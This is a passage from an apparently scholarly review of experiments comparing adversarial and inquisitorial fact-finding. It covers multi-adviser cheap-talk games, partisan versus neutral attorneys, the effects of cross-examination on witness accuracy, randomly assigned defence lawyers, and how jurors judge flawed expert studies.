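Free talk produces much the same result. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which a receiver tried to match a hidden number between 0 and 100. One adviser wanted her to choose a number above the truth by a fixed amount, and the other wanted one below it by the same amount. When that amount was 10, her typical error was about 9.7 with both advisers and 11.6 with one. When it was 20, the errors were 17.5 and 19.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each treatment had only four independent groups,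 so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the second adviser.

Battaglini and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain to a "confusion effect". When receivers had only one adviser, they tended to follow the advice, which was biased but related to the truth. When two advisers made conflicting recommendations, receivers sometimes ignored both and chose the midpoint of the scale, 50. With the larger bias, almost 11% of choices fell within half a point of 50, although the hidden number was that close to 50 in only 0.5% of rounds.

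Minozzi and Woon (2019) had advisers speak one after the other and varied whether their biases were aligned or opposed. A second opinion did not improve decisions in either case. Receivers recognised that the advisers were exaggerating and adjusted for it, so they learned more from one adviser than theory predicted, and no more from two.

### Why the results differ

In an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders, whose biases the receiver did not know, reported a number at the same time. They exaggerated more and more as the rounds went on, and Minozzi and Woon conclude that communication unravelled. Albertazzi and colleagues describe the outcome of the same experiment as close to full revelation. Both descriptions may be fair. Battaglini and colleagues note that the receivers averaged the two messages, and if one sender overstates by 30 and the other understates by 30,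 the average is exact even though neither message is believable. Averaging works for a quantity such as damages, but a juror can't use it to decide whether a bite mark came from a particular man's teeth.

Opposition helps even less when rivals make claims about different things. *Trust me* (2022), an early version of a paper that Agranov and colleagues published in 2023, describes an experiment with sellers who knew the quality of their own goods. Competition left buyers and sellers worse off. Sellers of poor goods lied more when they had a rival, even when lying was costly, and Albertazzi and colleagues add that competition also made buyers more credulous. Each seller made claims about his own product, so competition gave him a reason to lie without giving his rival the knowledge to expose him.

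Two senders do better when a question has separable parts. Suppose a woman choosing a heating system has one adviser with a reason to lie only about the price and another with a reason to lie only about the noise. She can believe the first about the noise and the second about the price. Lai, Lim and Wang (2014) tested this principle in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. Their participants behaved largely as the theory predicts when each sender shared an interest with the receiver on one part of the question, and less so when the experimenters removed that overlap. Battaglini and colleagues report that receivers in this line of work made better decisions with two senders than with one. But the result depends heavily on the setting. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) found full revelation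 only in particular cases, and receivers usually got only partial information.

Competition also helped when senders could stay silent but could not lie, which is the situation Milgrom and Roberts assumed. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Sheth in which rivalry led such senders to disclose significantly more. Receivers benefited, though some information still stayed hidden.

We can learn little about argument from most of these experiments, because the senders could transmit only a number or a choice. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2024) suggests that this restriction may encourage exaggeration. A sender who can say only "70" cannot explain why the answer is not 40, and the receiver has nothing to check. The SAT experiments let rivals explain themselves, but only in three short turns and about problems that many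 listeners could have solved alone.

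## Party-run and judge-run fact-finding compared

In the experiments with informed rivals, the researchers gave both sides the answer, but lawyers have to find the facts themselves and then choose which to pass on. In the early 1970s Thibaut and Walker, with a graduate student, Allan Lind, began testing whether opposed lawyers do this better than neutral ones.

Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) started by studying the judge. The legal scholar Lon Fuller had argued that people deciding a case tend to fit it too quickly to a familiar pattern, and that hearing two opposed sides restrains this tendency. As Damaska describes the experiment, college students acted as judges in a case about a tavern brawl. They had to decide whether a man who had responded to an assault with force had gone beyond lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 on each side. In the inquisitorial version,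 one person read all 50. In the adversarial version, a "prosecution" student read the 25 that hurt the man's case and a "defense" student read the others.

Beforehand, the researchers had read half of the judges a series of cases in which most such acts were unlawful, to lead them to expect guilt. These judges convicted more often when they heard one presenter than when they heard two. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements. Among judges without the expectation, the number of presenters made no significant difference.

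Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the group's book *Procedural Justice* in 1977, suggest an explanation. Listeners expect an advocate to be one-sided and discount what he says, but they are less critical of someone who seems neutral. If so, the benefit came from knowing that each speaker was partisan, not from extra information, since both groups heard the same 50 facts.

Damaska's main objection was that the case had no right answer. The students who resisted their expectation of guilt may have been the ones who got it wrong. Someone who hears that most such acts were unlawful, and then hears evenly balanced facts, has some reason to lean towards guilt, though a court would want to judge each defendant on his own conduct. Damaska also pointed out that an evenly balanced case is unusual in that a slight push either way can decide it. He thought the difference between the two versions might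 disappear if the judges had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

Damaska also doubted that the experiment was about evidence. The students heard finished statements of fact and had no reason to question them, so the task was closer to hearing closing speeches than to hearing witnesses. The judge was also passive in both versions, although an active judge is the defining feature of inquisitorial procedure. The researchers had acknowledged this, but considered their design a "considerable movement" towards the pure models. Damaska accepted only the narrower finding that, in close cases, two opposed summaries of the established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one summary does. That finding still gives some support to what the Supreme Court said in *Herring* about the value of closing argument.

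### The weaker side digs harder

The group's next experiment, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), studied the lawyers. In it, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a similar case. A man in a tavern had knocked his friend down and thrown something at him, and the friend had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case, at a price that rose with each purchase. They paid in points, which they believed would partly determine their earnings, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

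Half of the students were partisans. The researchers told them to advance one party's interests and made part of their pay depend on a favourable verdict. The other half were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student also learned whether the opposing attorney was supposedly partisan or neutral. The researchers controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured the student's own side.

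Partisan attorneys bought significantly more facts than neutral attorneys only when the evidence was going against them, about 26 on average compared with 20. Lind and colleagues suggest that a neutral attorney can stop once he feels confident about what happened, whereas a partisan who has found mostly unfavorable facts still needs evidence that could win the case.

The two groups differed far more in what they passed on to the judge. Neutral attorneys presented roughly the mix of facts they had found, while partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client.

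Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what the judge would have received from both attorneys together. The table shows the percentage of facts favouring party A, then the percentage favouring party B. Where both attorneys had the same role, the bottom row is the middle row with the parties swapped.

| Facts found (A–B) | Two neutral attorneys | Partisan for A, neutral opponent | Two partisans |
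|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

A single partisan always biased the record in his client's favour. Lind and colleagues compare this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor less so, and note that it would suit a society that wanted to give defendants a constant advantage. Two partisans did not distort a balanced case, but they made a one-sided case look more even than it was.

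Leaving out unfavourable facts doesn't produce this effect by itself. Suppose a quarter of the facts favour A and each attorney buys 20. A's attorney finds 5 that favour A, and B's attorney finds 15 that favour B. If each passes on only those, the judge sees 5 facts for A and 15 for B, which is the correct mix.

The distortion appears when the attorneys search unequally. When both attorneys were partisan, those with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average and those with the stronger case bought 17. If a quarter of the former and three quarters of the latter favour the buyer's own side, the judge sees about 7 facts for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger. The weaker side's share is then 35%, very close to the 36% in the experiment.

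This also shows that Froeb and Kobayashi's result about naive juries is fragile. In their coin-flipping model, the reported evidence matches the truth because both litigants end up flipping the same number of times. The law students didn't search equally, and real litigants may not either.

The experiment gives little support to the claim that partisans bring out more facts. In a lopsided case, two partisan attorneys together bought about 44 facts and two neutral attorneys about 42, so partisanship mostly changed which attorney did the searching. Partisan pairs gave the judge about 18 or 19 different facts and neutral pairs about 20, but the difference was not statistically significant.

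Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the extra searching. If the first few facts happen to favour B by chance, a neutral attorney may stop too soon and pass on the false impression, while A's attorney keeps looking and may correct it. They acknowledged that if the early evidence is accurate, the same searching makes B's case look weaker than it is. Their experiment does show this distortion, though the figures for lopsided cases with two partisans come from only eight pairs of students. It could not show the benefit, because the researchers fixed the mix of facts in advance and further searching never revealed a different one.

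Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like these students, who each had only one case. An overworked public defender with many cases may seek a good plea bargain in one that looks bad and put his effort into those he can win. If so, the weaker side would search less for evidence than the stronger side, and the record would become more lopsided.

### Why partisans sometimes gave away bad facts

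Partisan attorneys disclosed slightly more unfavourable evidence when they thought their opponent was also partisan. On a scale from 0 (passing on the same mix of facts they had found) to 1 (the greatest possible slant), they averaged about 0.95 against a neutral opponent and 0.85 against a partisan one.

Lind and colleagues suggest that an attorney facing a determined opponent wanted to win so badly that he misread some harmful facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that he may have expected the opponent to reveal the harmful facts anyway and thought they would do less damage if he mentioned them first. Defence lawyers do this when they ask their own client about his criminal record.

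The questionnaires support the first explanation. The attorneys who most overestimated how much of the evidence favoured their side also tended to pass on more evidence that didn't. Later research found the same kind of misjudgement. In experiments described by Spamann (2024), students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute overestimated the strength of their case after half an hour's preparation, and negotiations then stalled. In one of these experiments, Babcock and colleagues (1997) eliminated the problem by having participants first write down the weaknesses in their own case. Spamann cautions that being a party may affect people differently from being an advocate. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) concludes that an adversarial role does distort how lawyers interpret evidence.

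A lawyer who deceives himself in this way may accidentally inform the judge by handing over a damaging document that he thinks is harmless. But he may also misjudge whether his case is worth fighting.

### Were these fair comparisons?

Diamond and Zeisel mainly objected that the group had compared extremes. They wrote that opposing lawyers in European courts contest the case and usually suggest the evidence, and that American judges sometimes ask questions. They called some of the experimental versions of inquisitorial procedure "only parodies of the real world", and outperforming those versions does not show which real system is better. They added that the best arrangement might lie between the two extremes.

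Damaska's proposed experiment with a filmed crime would have met part of this criticism. The inquisitorial judge would question the witnesses himself, perhaps with a file summarising what they saw. In the adversarial version, skilled lawyers would prepare and cross-examine the witnesses. Some judges would first watch film clips that led them to expect guilt. Damaska still simplified the European trial by leaving out the few questions that lawyers there can ask after the judge.

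The North Carolina group later studied a wider range of procedures. In *Procedure* (1976), LaTour, Houlden and colleagues described twelve procedures to 128 students in North Carolina and 128 in Hamburg. These ranged from total control by the decision-maker to total control by the disputants, and some had an active judge. The researchers asked which procedures the students preferred, but did not test which led to correct decisions.

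A preference for a procedure is poor evidence of its accuracy. LaTour and colleagues report that in one of the group's earlier studies, people on every side liked adversarial procedure best, but those with the evidence against them liked it more than those with the evidence in their favour. Their stronger preference makes sense if two partisans can turn a 25–75 case against them into a 36–64 one.

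Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice adversarial procedure produced depended heavily on how the dispute ended, while their views of inquisitorial procedure did not.

In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that purely scientific disputes should go to an inquisitorial body and that legal cases, which they saw as conflicts of interest, should go to adversarial trials. In *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2020), Sevier found that the public divides disputes differently, seeing a murder case about who did it as mainly a search for truth. People also associate inquisitorial procedure with factual accuracy and adversarial procedure with fair treatment, and they accept a decision more readily when the procedure suits the dispute.

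### What the parties spend

*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) compared the procedures' costs. Its 234 participants, students in Lausanne, played doctors and patients in a malpractice game. A doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. If the case went to trial, each side secretly chose how much to spend. The higher spender won, except that the side in the right (a careful doctor or a careless doctor's patient) had a head start. The damages were 100 points, and neither side got back what it spent.

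The two procedures differed only in the size of the head start. In the adversarial version it was 20 points, so a careless doctor had to outspend the patient by at least that much to win. In the inquisitorial version it was 70 points, to represent a judge who gathers more of the evidence.

When the parties could not settle, they spent an average of 53 points each under adversarial procedure and 41 under inquisitorial procedure. When they could settle but failed to, they spent more, 75 and 51 points. Inquisitorial procedure reduced spending, but by less than the theory predicted. Players who understood the game perfectly would have spent an average of 40 points under adversarial procedure and only 15 under inquisitorial procedure. The more expensive adversarial procedure also led to more settlements, with parties settling 51% of cases, compared with 43.5% under inquisitorial procedure.

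Careful doctors won more often under inquisitorial procedure, and careless ones won less often. This is little evidence about real judges, because the researchers built the advantage into the game by assuming that a judge's own investigation favours the side in the right. The theory predicts that a careful doctor will win 52% of adversarial trials and a careless one 48%, a truth advantage of 4 percentage points. For inquisitorial trials with the larger head start, it predicts 74.5% and 25.5%, an advantage of 49 points. A judge who favoured the wrong side would do corresponding harm.

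More surprisingly, adversarial verdicts were more accurate than the theory predicted. One reason is that patients spent about 13 points less against a careful doctor than against a careless one, although in theory they should have spent more to make up for their weaker case. Doctors, like the law students, tried harder when the facts were against them, spending more when they had been careless.

### Who knows where to look

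Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) came closer to the comparison that Damaska wanted. The disputes in their experiment had a right answer, and the procedures differed in who controlled the fact-finding. According to Guerra and colleagues, adversarial referees stayed passive until they made their decision, while the two parties developed and presented the facts. Inquisitorial referees ran the fact-finding themselves and treated the parties as witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

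The party who should have lost had information that would discredit his case. When only he knew about it, inquisitorial procedure brought out more of the facts and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent had some clue to what it was, adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

Suppose a brother and sister both claim a painting, and the brother has a letter in which he gave it to her. If she never received the letter and doesn't know it exists, her lawyer has no reason to ask for it, and the brother won't volunteer it. But if she remembers an aunt mentioning such a letter, her lawyer can ask the brother about it directly, while a judge who has never heard the aunt's remark may not think to ask.

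A clue helps the sister's lawyer for obvious reasons, but it is less clear why a judge does better than the lawyer when there is no clue and neither of them knows about the letter. The judge may do better because he has no case of his own to present and can spend all his time questioning both parties, while the lawyer may concentrate on showing why the sister should get the painting.

The result also shows a limit of Milgrom and Roberts's argument that opposed parties will complete the record. The landlord of the flooded shop had a copy of the receipt and only had to decide whether to produce it. In Block and his colleagues' experiment, the party with a reason to expose the fact did not know it. The conflict of interest gave him a motive to look for it, but that motive was not enough without a clue.

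Sometimes the referee had to decide without learning the decisive fact. In Shin's theory, an adversarial referee should then count the parties' silence against whichever one was more likely to have had proof. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that their referees did not reason this way. Guerra and colleagues report that in the version of the study published in 2004, inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases, the opposite of what Shin predicted.

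Adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory suggests they would. In the experiment by Battaglini and colleagues, some people similarly chose the midpoint when two advisers contradicted each other. Splitting the money avoids choosing a side, but it can lead to larger errors. Suppose $100 is at stake and the silence makes it 90% likely that the plaintiff deserves all of it. An equal split will be wrong by $50 every time, while giving her the full amount will be wrong by $100 one time in ten, or $10 on average.

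The comparison of these leftover cases is imperfect because each procedure had already brought out the facts it was good at finding, so the remaining disputes may have differed in difficulty. Both studies also concern a single hidden fact that would settle the matter if it came out. They provide little insight into cases like Krone's, where the jurors had the dentists' evidence and had to decide what it meant.

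Kobayashi and Froeb describe the choice between party-run and judge-run fact-finding as a trade-off between the parties' better information and the judge's neutrality. The experiment by Block and his colleagues suggests that the better procedure depends on which party has the information. Letting the parties run the search works better if the side in the right knows roughly what to look for, but a judge with the power to investigate does better if only the side in the wrong knows.

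Rules about what the parties must tell each other before trial can change whether party-run or judge-run fact-finding is more accurate. Damaska notes that opposing parties are often reluctant to share what they have found, while an official who prepares a case for an inquisitorial court normally passes everything on. If a rule made the brother list his letters about the painting, his sister's lawyer would know which one to ask for.

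## Cross-examination and unequal lawyers

In common-law courts, a lawyer's main tool for getting the truth out of an unwilling witness is cross-examination, in which she questions the other side's witnesses after they have testified. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Several Supreme Court justices have quoted him in defending it, as Greathouse notes in *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?* (2009). Many lawyers also believe that cross-examination poses no problem for a truthful witness, according to *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012).

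Wigmore himself was less confident about that. Fluet and Lanzi point out that soon after the famous phrase he warned that a lawyer can "make the truth appear like falsehood". If cross-examination can damage honest testimony as well as false, it helps a lay judge only when it damages false testimony more.

### Judging honesty by demeanour

One argument for questioning witnesses in person is that jurors can watch them answer. But people are poor at spotting lies this way. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing when half of the statements are lies. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

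Witnesses in court may not divide evenly into liars and truth-tellers. Suppose 90 witnesses in 100 are honest. A juror with these detection rates would judge about 60 of them correctly, while a juror who believed everyone would be right about 90. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the 2006 data with attention to their reliance on equal numbers of lies and truths.

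*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a 2019 simulation by Luke, which found that if journals slightly favoured positive results, the published evidence would look much the same even if nobody could detect lies. The most widely used formal method of lie detection scores a statement for features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. An analyst who set the threshold to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true statements as lies.

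Cross-examination may make demeanour more misleading. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. An honest witness who stumbles over a confusing question can easily seem incompetent.

### Questioning that changes true answers

Lawyers are good at asking confusing questions. Zajac and colleagues quote one from a real trial: "So neither of your brothers weren't there?" They also describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which over 90% of children could tell whether they had understood a simply worded question. When the children thought they had understood a question in lawyers' language, they were right only 54% of the time.

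Zajac and Hayne (2003) tested how this kind of questioning affects the accuracy of children's answers. They took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what had happened and asked them four yes-or-no questions about the visit. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. She might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that somebody had probably told him to say so. Most of the reasons she gave for disbelieving the children came from court transcripts.

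Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Their final accuracy did not differ significantly from the 50% expected from guessing, even among those whose original answers had all been correct.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better in a 2006 repeat of the experiment. They were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers. Their accuracy fell considerably because most of their answers were right to begin with. If children start with 90 right answers out of 100 and change 43% of the right ones, they lose about 39, and even correcting all ten mistakes would leave them with only 61. At that rate, cross-examination could improve accuracy only if fewer than about 70% of the original answers were right.

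A second interview can reduce accuracy whatever the questions are, so O'Neill and Zajac (2012) asked some children the original questions again and cross-examined others. Accuracy fell in both groups, but it fell several times further among the cross-examined children.

These interviews differ from real trials. The interviewer followed a script and challenged every answer, while a real lawyer adapts to the witness and concentrates on the testimony that hurts her client. When Crossman and colleagues had experienced trial lawyers question 12 young children without a script, many who had come to believe false things about an event answered accurately under cross-examination. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, but with 12 children it could hardly have been unless it was very large. However, the scripted interviews were short, took place at school and mostly concerned a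 pleasant outing, so a courtroom could be harder on a child.

In transcripts of sexual abuse trials, 75% of complainants aged 5 to 13 changed at least one part of their account during cross-examination, and some withdrew their allegations. The transcripts can't show which version was true.

Cross-examination can make adults' testimony less accurate too. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others watched in pairs and then discussed it, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions, and these students recalled the theft less accurately. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone, trying to change their testimony on four points. Sixteen of the 22 changed at least one, and accuracy fell by 26%. Students in both groups changed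 right answers as well as wrong ones. Afterwards the two groups were equally accurate, so the questioning seems to have hidden a real difference in how well they remembered the theft. With so few students, though, a remaining difference in accuracy would have been easy to miss.

The witnesses in these experiments were honest, but Wigmore's claim is mainly about exposing false testimony. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) therefore coached some of their 149 children to lie, either by accusing someone of a misdeed they hadn't witnessed or by denying one they had. Most of the coached children lied at first. More of those who lied then told the truth under cross-examination than in a repeat of the first interview. But cross-examination also led children who had truthfully reported a misdeed to retract their reports.

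To tell liars from honest witnesses, a judge needs liars to change their stories more under cross-examination. Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, found no such difference. Some parents coached their children to say falsely that two activities had taken place during a session of computer games. For the other children, the activities really had happened. Under cross-examination, the liars became more accurate and the honest children became correspondingly less accurate. A judge who saw a child back down would therefore have learned little about whether the original story was true.

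### Why the witness's own lawyer should get another turn

Fluet and Lanzi modelled a dispute in which everyone knows that questioning can discredit honest people. A plaintiff has to prove her case to an arbitrator, and there may be one or two relevant documents. In their numerical example, the first document points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the second, if it exists, is conclusive. Either side can hide a document but not forge one. If the plaintiff produces only a favourable first document and the defendant produces nothing, the arbitrator must consider whether she is hiding a second.

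Cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether a plaintiff is hiding something. Harsher questioning trips up more plaintiffs who are, but also more who aren't. The defendant's lawyer wants her to fail either way, so he makes the questioning as harsh as he can without making the arbitrator disregard the result.

In the example, of every 100 plaintiffs in this position, about 83 are hiding nothing and 17 are hiding the second document. The questioning trips up 44% of the first group and 85% of the second, or about 51 people. Roughly half of these 51 deserve to win. When the arbitrator rules against all of them, he makes about as many new mistakes as he corrects, but more of the errors now hurt plaintiffs.

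Decisions get worse because the parties anticipate this. The plaintiff can now lose even with honest evidence, so she puts less effort into finding it, and her chance of finding any falls from 86% to 79%. The defendant can rely on questioning instead of finding his own documents, and his chance of finding them falls from 50% to 31%. With less evidence, the arbitrator decides 73.7% of cases correctly, compared with 76.8% when neither party may cross-examine.

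Re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer questions her again, limits the harm. Suppose a cross-examiner gets a shop manager to admit that she deleted some emails a week before the lawsuit. Her lawyer can then ask why, and she can explain that the shop clears old emails every January. A cross-examiner who expects this has to choose questions that will still do damage after the witness explains her answers. In the numerical example, he then trips up only 5% of the plaintiffs who are hiding nothing and 55% of those who are hiding something. The arbitrator gets 77.4% of cases right, slightly more than without any questioning.

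That small gain depends on an assumption about what questioning tends to reveal. Under a different assumption, the arbitrator is right 71.7% of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0% when re-examination follows, both lower than with no questioning. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should allow both kinds of questioning or neither, though follow-up questions from the judge could replace re-examination. Their arbitrator also knows exactly how often honest people fail the test, and a juror who thought they never fail would do worse.

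Another experiment with children suggests that re-examination might recover accurate answers lost in cross-examination. Righarts and colleagues found that children cross-examined within three days did as badly as those cross-examined after eight months, so fading memory was not the main problem. A week after the cross-examination, an adult who had accompanied the children on the original outing asked them the first interview's questions again, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. Apparently they had given way to the questioner but still remembered what happened. A lawyer re-examining a child in court, minutes after the cross-examination and in front of the same people, might not do as well.

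### What questioning can expose

Cross-examination is more promising when it produces something the listener can check. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that the best evidence of a lie is still a contradiction, with the speaker's earlier statements or with independent facts. Interviewers can make contradictions more likely by letting a suspect tell his whole story first and revealing what they know late and gradually.

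Suppose the police have a receipt showing that a suspect bought petrol across town at nine. If they show it to him before he gives his account, he can work the trip into his story, but if he has already said he was at home all evening, he has to explain the contradiction. In studies of mock crimes, guilty people contradicted the evidence far more often when the interviewer held it back. Innocent people sometimes contradicted it too, because they forgot or misremembered things. Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

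This complicates the case for making the parties share evidence before trial. Sharing helps an honest party know what to ask about, but it also lets a lying witness see what he will have to explain.

Fiction tends to show cross-examination at its best. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* describes a scene in the film *My Cousin Vinny* in which a defence lawyer tests an eyewitness's poor vision in the courtroom, and she concedes that she may not have seen the killers clearly. The jurors can watch her fail the test, so they don't have to trust the lawyer or read her face. Lawyers can seldom arrange such a simple test when they question a scientific expert.

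Greathouse tested late disclosure in a mock courtroom. Some of her 106 participants saw an accomplice steal a wallet and others did not, and she had them testify truthfully or lie about it. Some faced traditional cross-examination, some faced questioning that mentioned security footage only at the end, and some were not cross-examined. She edited 105 of the testimonies into a half-hour theft trial and showed them to 419 members of the public.

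Liars who faced the late surprise reported more discomfort than liars who faced traditional questions, and they were less likely to offer an explanation for the footage. But the mock jurors rated liars and honest witnesses as equally honest, whichever kind of cross-examination they saw, or if they saw none. The footage may have been too weak. It placed the witness and the defendant beside the wallet but didn't show who took it, so a witness who had misstated where he stood could still be telling the truth about the theft.

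Many witnesses are sincere but mistaken, so a cross-examiner has no lie to expose. Greathouse describes an experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979) with witnesses who had picked either the real culprit of a staged theft or an innocent person. When the questions were leading, jurors believed 84% of the accurate witnesses and 73% of the mistaken ones. When the questions were mostly open-ended, they believed 76% of the accurate witnesses and 86% of the mistaken ones. This is some of the best evidence for cross-examination, since leading questions turned a 10-point disadvantage for accurate witnesses into an 11-point advantage. But when Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor (1989) had lawyers conduct the questioning, jurors were no more inclined to convict on accurate testimony than on mistaken testimony.

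Cross-examination also did poorly in a more recent test. Telling an eyewitness that she picked the right person makes it harder for observers to judge whether she is accurate. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023) had 128 people evaluate testimony with or without cross-examination, and cross-examination did not solve this problem.

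Even a real contradiction in a witness's testimony can mislead. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) found that jurors convicted less often when a cross-examiner exposed inconsistencies in an eyewitness's account of central details. But Greathouse points out that inconsistent witnesses are not always inaccurate. A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is wrong, and the judge may still have to work out which.

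### When chance assigns the lawyer

In the 1989 experiment, experienced lawyers had no more effect on the jurors than inexperienced ones. In real cases, lawyers can help in many more ways, including finding witnesses, negotiating with the other side and advising the client. But good lawyers may also attract stronger cases, which makes their effect hard to measure. Some places have assigned lawyers to poor clients more or less at random, so different lawyers' clients should have equally strong cases on average.

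Philadelphia randomly assigned lawyers to murder defendants who couldn't afford one. One in five got a public defender, and the rest got a private lawyer appointed by the court. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), Anderson and Heaton found that having a public defender reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. The methods used in earlier studies, which did not rely on random assignment, would have suggested a much smaller effect.

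Anderson and Heaton also interviewed judges and lawyers, and concluded that the appointed lawyers prepared less thoroughly because they were poorly paid, worked in relative isolation and sometimes had conflicts of interest, while the defenders had steady salaries and worked in teams. If so, much of the difference came from how much searching the lawyers did, as in the model with nine draws against one, rather than from courtroom skill.

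Results also differ between lawyers in the same office. Abrams and Yoon studied felony cases that the public defender's office in Las Vegas randomly assigned to its lawyers. They reported in *The Luck of the Draw* (2007) that clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience served 17% less time on average than clients of a lawyer in her first year.

Having a lawyer at all can matter even more. Seron and colleagues' 2001 paper, *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, reports a randomised experiment in New York City's housing court. The court ruled against 51% of tenants without a lawyer and 22% of those with one.

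### Does a better lawyer make the verdict more accurate?

These studies show that outcomes depend on something other than the facts of the case, but they don't show which outcomes were right. Suppose courts convict 80 of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers. A 19% reduction would mean about 65 convictions per 100 for the public defenders. Because chance decided who got which lawyer, both groups should include about the same number of guilty people. If that number is 80, at least 15 guilty clients of the public defenders escaped conviction. If it is 65, courts convicted at least 15 innocent clients of the appointed lawyers. If it is in between, both groups contain errors, and whatever the number is, the errors in the two groups must total at least 15.

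Even this calculation treats a murder conviction as either right or wrong, although the same killing may count as manslaughter, and a jury that acquits a guilty man for lack of proof has followed the law. Anderson and Heaton found no difference in the total number of charges on which courts convicted the two groups, which suggests that the defenders often secured a conviction for a less serious crime rather than an acquittal. The Las Vegas results are even harder to interpret because there is no independently correct length for a prison sentence.

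A tenant's lawyer may be correcting errors. If a landlord has neglected repairs, the tenant may owe less than the landlord claims and may not know she can raise this in court. But a lawyer may also find a procedural fault in the claim against a tenant who owes every dollar. Either would reduce the number of judgments against tenants, and random assignment can't distinguish between them.

To do that, researchers would need to know who is in the right, so that they could compare how much a better lawyer helps those people with how much she helps everyone else. In AI debate, researchers can choose questions with known answers and remove differences in skill by having a model argue against a copy of itself.

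## Opposing expert witnesses

A lawyer can test an ordinary witness against a receipt or an earlier statement. Experts are harder to test because they testify about things the jurors don't know. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal judges must check that scientific evidence is reliable before jurors hear it. Judges can ask whether the underlying theory is testable, how often the method goes wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed the work and whether the field accepts it.

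The Court expected judges to admit some weak science. It called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence."

For this to work, the opposing lawyer has to find the flaw and the jurors have to understand it. Jurors also have to tell good criticism from bad, since lawyers will criticise sound experts too.

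### Who notices a flawed study?

The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has tested these assumptions for three decades and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In 2000 she and McAuliff asked judges whether they would let a psychologist testify about her own study in a sexual harassment case. The study's quality made no reliable difference to their decisions. Of the judges who read about a sound study, 17% would have admitted the testimony, compared with 11%, 17% and 24% for three flawed versions.

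Lawyers did no better with the same materials. Almost all (95%) said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whether the study was sound or flawed. They questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones.

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave jury-eligible adults a similar case. The expert had studied whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and then a woman who didn't know which they had seen interviewed them. The flawed versions each changed one thing:

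- All the men saw sexualised advertisements, so there was no control group to compare them with.
- A different woman interviewed each group, so any difference might have come from the interviewers.
- The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations might have affected the results.

The jurors rated the evidence lower when the control group was missing, but not when it had either of the other two flaws. None of the flaws changed their verdicts, which are what matter for *Daubert*. Other research has found the same gap between noticing a weakness and acting on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference.

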